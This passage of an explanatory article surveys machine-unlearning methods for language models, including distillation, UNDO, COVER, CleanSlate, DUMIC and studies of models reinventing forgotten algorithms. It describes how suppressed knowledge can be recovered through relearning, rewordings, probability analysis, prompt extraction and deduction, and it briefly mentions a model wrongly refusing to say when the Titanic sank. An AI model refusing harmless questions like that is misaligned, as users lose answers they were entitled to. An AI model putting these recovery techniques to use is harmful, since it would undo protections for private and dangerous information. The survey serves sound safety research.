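The clean teacher doesn't exist in practice, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model unlearned by an ordinary method and distilled that into a fresh student. The student is trained on unlabelled text, including text that should be forgotten, but it learns to match the teacher's suppressed predictions instead of the real next words. These students relearned the forgotten abilities much more slowly than their teachers did, and some relearned them almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

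The result depends on how the teacher was unlearned. In the arithmetic test, a teacher unlearned with RMU kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still scored 6.8% on the forgotten operations. A teacher trained to spread its predictions on forgotten material as evenly as possible scored 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less than the other teacher's student, but more than the RMU teacher itself.

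The same dependence limits how well distillation can remove rewordings. If the teacher still gives "The language of Camões" a probability of 0.02, a student that copies it accurately on that question will do the same. Distillation can avoid passing on knowledge that never appears in the teacher's output, but the student may learn any wordings of the fact that do appear. An engineer would still have to suppress those wordings in the teacher before distilling.

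Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model partially and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The model is unchanged when α = 0 and starts again from random weights when α and β are both 1. Values in between save computation but preserve more of the old model. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation of full retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. That is still far too much computation for each erasure request. UNDO is more practical for a company that already distils its large models into smaller ones, since it could unlearn before distilling.

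UNDO also made unlearning on WMDP more robust, but its detailed experiments removed a whole language and whole arithmetic operations. Removing a single fact about a person whom the text mentions often may be harder. The experiments also mainly measured how quickly the student relearned what was removed, which doesn't show how often it leaks that knowledge in other wordings or in repeated samples.

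### Where the difficulty moves

The approaches differ in what an engineer no longer has to list and in what can go wrong instead.

| Approach | What it makes less important | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | Wording of the answer | Redirecting the hidden states of every relevant prompt |
| Editing the lookup layers | Format of the question and answer | Finding where the model looks up the fact |
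| TRU | Wording of the answer, and partly of the question | Recognising the topic every time |
| Filtering | Wording of both, if the filter misses nothing | Recognising the fact in every document |
| Distillation after unlearning | Knowledge that the teacher never shows | A teacher that doesn't leak, and a large amount of computation |

Of these methods, editing the lookup layers seems the most likely to act on the fact itself, but the evidence comes from short, simple facts. RMU and TRU mostly replace the problem of listing answers with the problem of recognising prompts. Filtering and distillation protect better against relearning, but the effort they require is easier to justify for a dangerous subject than for one person's birthplace.

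## How far should the suppression reach?

Suppose an engineer can make a model forget that Mara Velt writes in Portuguese only by training against particular wordings. Each wording, prompt or language added to the forget set suppresses another way of stating the fact. It also trains the model against the word "Portuguese", which the model should still produce in true statements such as "Most Brazilian newspapers are in Portuguese". The first few additions lower the fact probability the most. In the earlier tree of answers, blocking "Portuguese" after four prefixes cut that probability from 0.80 to about 0.175, and most of what remained was spread over rare wordings. Blocking one more rare wording lowers it very little but may do as much damage to other uses of the word as blocking the first wording did.

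The damage can be severe for individual words. Scholten and colleagues measured an average drop of 0.12 on Wikipedia passages after NPO, but many words that the comparison model predicted with a probability near 1 fell to nearly 0. This test used 100 passages and a single run with Phi-1.5. Most words in a forget set belong to ordinary sentence structure and have little to do with the fact, so training against whole answers suppresses many words unintentionally.

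### Unlearning in more languages

Skow and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of unlearning in more languages. They took the nine models that had learned the facts in six languages and compared unlearning in English alone with unlearning in three languages or in all six.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that fully reveal the fact | Gibberish answers | Drop in probability of answers to keep |
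|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best set of three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Unlearning in all six languages left a quarter as many full leaks as unlearning in English alone, but produced more than five times as much gibberish. The gibberish figures cover only questions about the forgotten facts, where an unreadable answer reveals nothing. Unlearning in all six languages damaged retained facts practically as much as unlearning in English alone. Skow and colleagues write that it does more damage, which is true when compared with the best set of three languages, but they had chosen that set partly for its low damage.

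Using every language also requires a translation of every forget-set example. Skow and colleagues therefore developed COVER, which picks a few languages for unlearning in the hope that forgetting will spread to the others. It relies on how similarly the model represents the same question in two languages. For a harmless question i, a source language s and a target language t, it calculates

margin = similarity(i in s, i in t) − highest similarity(i in s, any other question in t)

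Similarity here is the cosine similarity of the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt. A high margin means that the model represents a question and its translation alike and can still tell that question from others. COVER averages the margins over many questions to get M(s→t). The simplest version then chooses the set of source languages S with the highest value of

coverage(S) = average over the remaining languages t of the highest M(s→t) for any s in S

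Since only the best source counts for each remaining language, a second source that covers the same languages as the first adds nothing. This may be why combining the three languages that work best individually is unreliable. The full version of COVER adds five features, such as coverage of the worst-covered language, and weights them using the results of 180 earlier choices of languages. Choosing languages for a new request requires only harmless questions and the unchanged model.

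In six tests on new TOFU forget sets, COVER chose three of six languages. Residual access in the other three was 7.8% to 27.3% lower, in relative terms, than the average for all 20 possible choices, but the models still kept between 27% and 45% of their access in those languages. The weakest result came from Llama, where residual access was 44.9%, compared with an average of 48.7%. Reusing the best set from an earlier request would have lowered it to 37.4%. For the other two models, the full version of COVER chose the same languages as the simple formula, so the extra features made no difference.

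The choice of languages matters. In one run with Qwen, unlearning in Arabic, Nepali and Swahili left 8% of the access in the other languages, while replacing Arabic with Hindi left 72%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counts only the languages not used for unlearning. The first set left out Hindi, which shares a script with Nepali, and the second left out Arabic. Over five runs, the best and worst sets for Qwen left 34% and 66%.

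COVER helped less on real text. On 100 news documents that people had translated into eight languages, it reduced residual access by 6.1% for one model and 2.6% for another when prompts came from the beginning of a document. When prompts came from the middle, the reductions were 2.0% and 0.9%.

### When a request names only a song or book

All these experiments start with a list of examples to forget, but a music publisher is more likely to name a song and leave the company to find the text. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces CleanSlate, a benchmark for this situation with 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. Each request names 50 works that the model can partly recite. Software then has to choose the training examples for an ordinary unlearning method. The aim is to stop the model from reciting the named works while preserving its ability to recite other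 works and answer questions about their content.

The text is hard to find because copies and fragments of it are scattered. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file, a news story about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich, and one training collection has matching fragments in at least 147 documents. Some of the text can be older than the work. About 20% of a recent song by The Weeknd matches earlier documents in runs of seven words, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

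Jha and colleagues compared two kinds of forget set. The first contained documents that search programs retrieved because they shared words or exact passages with the named works. The second contained the passages later used to test the model, which no company could count on having. They counted a 100-character passage as reproducible if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.001 after the preceding 100 characters. The table shows averages over three models for one of the search programs. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the logits of the words to forget.

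| Forget set | Method | Fewer reproducible passages in named works | Fewer in other works | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Retrieved documents | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Retrieved documents | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
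| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

In a larger group of six models, SimNPO training on retrieved documents removed about 21% of the reproducible passages from the named works and between 23% and 26% from other works. Training on the test passages removed 99.4% from the named works and 86.3% from other works. The two kinds of forget set differ in size, so the amount of training may explain some of the difference. With UNDIAL, the retrieved documents worked almost as well as the test passages, so a poor result with one method does not prove that the search program chose badly.

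Every combination that suppressed the named works also suppressed most recitation of other works. Jha and colleagues suggest this happens because songs and books share phrases. Suppressing enough continuations could also teach a model to stop reciting altogether, since every training example asks it to continue a passage. The UNDIAL results in Jha and colleagues' study fit this explanation. After training on the test passages, models lost most of their ability to recite other works, but their accuracy on questions about the content of songs and books fell by only 2.6 percentage points. CleanSlate treats keeping the facts as the right outcome because it aims to suppress only the exact text. For someone who wants a fact forgotten, the result is further evidence that a model can stop reciting a text and still retain the facts in it.

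### Suppression that points to the answer

Training can also make the right answer too unlikely. A model that is always wrong on yes-or-no questions reveals as much as one that is always right, because a questioner can reverse its answers. Questions with more options have the same weakness. Suppose Velt's language is one of four options, and the unlearned model picks at random among the three wrong ones. After ten answers, there is a 95% chance that "Portuguese" is the only option it hasn't picked. A model that had never learned the fact would sometimes pick "Portuguese" too.

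In Scholten and colleagues' multiple-choice test, this kind of weakness appeared with NPO but not with partial model collapse. The NPO model often gave one of the four options a very low probability, and that option was correct much more often than the 25% expected by chance. The test was again a single run with Phi-1.5. To exploit the weakness, an attacker needs the model's probabilities, which companies often hide, or enough sampled answers to estimate them.

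Suppressing an answer can also reveal the question. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) reports that an attack could reconstruct many of the forgotten prompts from an NPO model's changed behaviour, even though the model no longer gave the answers. Even without its answer, a prompt such as "Which clinic treated Mara Velt for depression?" discloses that Velt was treated for depression.

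These signs of tampering have one legitimate use, since they are also evidence that a company carried out a deletion. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose measuring that evidence by comparing the original model's probabilities P₀ with the unlearned model's probabilities P:

gap = average over the tokens of an answer of (log P₀ − log P)

If the gap is consistently larger for deleted text than for retained text, the company can show that it treated the two differently. An outsider doesn't have the original model and can only look for odd behaviour in the new one. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU for forgetting, retention, evidence of deletion and the absence of signs visible to outsiders. None passed all four tests. NPO failed only the retention test, so it left no clear sign in the behaviour they measured, but Scholten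 and colleagues found one in its option probabilities. When researchers find no sign, that result therefore applies only to the attack they tried.

Their remedy first widens the gap through further training where necessary, up to a margin of 6, which makes each token about 400 times less likely on average. The original model then drafts an answer. If the draft's gap is above a threshold, the software discards it and blocks its words before the model drafts again. This hides the unnaturally low probabilities from users, because the answers come from the original model. But the remedy only suppresses outputs, since the company has to keep running a model that still contains the deleted data.

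### When no correct answer is acceptable

Matching a retrained model also means accepting its correct guesses. Scholten and colleagues instead aimed to remove information from a model's outputs even if a model that never saw the data could infer it. Such inferences are common on TOFU, where the retrained model gave apparently correct answers to 62% of questions within 128 attempts. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a retrained model often answered correctly even when the answer seemed hard to guess.

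For private and dangerous facts, this goal makes sense. If a model outputs a private person's illness, the harm is the same whether the answer came from memorized text or a guess, and readers can't tell which. A correct instruction for making a pathogen more infectious also works however the model produced it. By this standard, the leak scores below what retraining would give are a success.

It is hard to withhold the right answer without singling it out. A model reveals nothing by elimination if it would respond the same way whatever the truth was. Refusing every question about the health of private individuals meets this condition, because the model gives the same refusal for the sick and the healthy. Refusing such questions about only one person hides the illness but shows that the person is a special case. The engineer therefore has to suppress more than the fact itself, but a broad scope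 also blocks useful answers. For example, the model told to protect "personal information" declined to say when the Titanic sank.

Visible suppression is less of a problem for dangerous knowledge, since nobody needs to hide that a model avoids designing pathogens. But the right answer must not become noticeably less likely than the other options, or an attacker could identify it from the probabilities.

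### Facts that a model can work out

A model may be able to deduce a fact that it no longer contains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that no longer contains the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but still contains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. To prevent the deduction, an engineer would also have to remove one of those two facts, even though nobody asked for its removal.

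Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for the smallest such loss. Suppose the target fact is that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter books, are siblings. A model can infer it from their shared father, Arthur, or from their shared mother, Molly. Each inference needs two facts, so removing either fact blocks it. The method, called DUMIC, works in three steps:

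1. Search for chains of facts that connect the two people, using the model's answers and names decoded from its hidden states.
2. Have a language model check whether each chain really implies the target fact, and discard facts that the original model doesn't hold with confidence.
3. Find the set of facts with the lowest total confidence that breaks every remaining chain, and unlearn it together with the target fact.

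The third step is a minimum cut, a standard problem in graph theory. If the model's confidence is 0.95 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.80 that he is Ginny's, 0.90 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.85 that she is Ginny's, the minimum cut removes the two facts about Ginny's parents, whose confidences add up to 1.65. The total for all four facts is 3.50.

Wang and colleagues report that this produces much deeper forgetting than removing only the target, with less damage than removing every supporting fact. But confidence is a crude measure of how useful a fact is, because the model may be less sure of a useful fact than of a trivial one. The method also breaks only the chains that the search finds, and a user can supply a removed fact by naming Ginny's parents in the prompt.

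Some knowledge follows from general reasoning rather than from a few identifiable facts. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested this with 20 well-known algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. They made three models forget each algorithm separately, using GRPO with a judge that rewarded readable answers that didn't disclose the algorithm. The training questions were about the algorithm as a concept and never asked the model to use it to solve a programming problem.

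The researchers then gave the models programming problems whose time limits normally can't be met without the forgotten algorithm. A model could run code, and after a failed attempt it received feedback from a second copy of itself. For each algorithm, the researchers used eight versions of the problem and ran 128 trials at each of three hint levels: no hint, a hint about the general approach, and a step-by-step description in words. The table shows the average percentage of successful trials.

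| Model | Version | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Original | 80.7 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Unlearned | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Original | 38.0 | 39.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Unlearned | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Original | 80.3 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Unlearned | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

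Between them, the unlearned models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms without hints, and most of those 11 were simple. The results with step-by-step hints show mainly that the models could still program, since anyone who can write such a hint already knows the algorithm. The results without hints matter more for unlearning. After unlearning Union-Find, a method for tracking which items belong to the same group, Qwen3-4B-Thinking disclosed nothing about it in 97% of its answers to direct questions, but solved 97% of the problems that call for it.

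It is hard to tell whether the models reinvented these algorithms or remembered them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning may have left some of the knowledge in place, so they treat the recovery rates as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to invent. The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants the algorithm suppressed, because the models produced working code either way.

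A model can also fail to recover an algorithm that it still contains. In another test, Zhao and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged and only blocked the tokens that begin algorithm names. Across four models, the average success rate without hints fell by 23 percentage points. For the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to cut a network in two, Qwen3-4B-Thinking dropped from 69.5% to zero, the same score as after unlearning. Its weights still held the same information about the algorithm, but it apparently relied on the name to retrieve it. Blocking the names also slightly lowered scores on general programming tests, which may explain a small part of the drop.

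The unlearned models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models would probably work out more of the algorithms. An engineer can't prevent this with a cut like DUMIC's, because Dijkstra's algorithm doesn't depend on two or three removable facts. It follows from keeping a list of distances and always extending the shortest one, an idea that a capable programmer might find while solving a problem that needs it. A model that couldn't find it would be worse at programming in general. If the model must not give anyone such a result, it or the software around it has to recognise the task and decline it.
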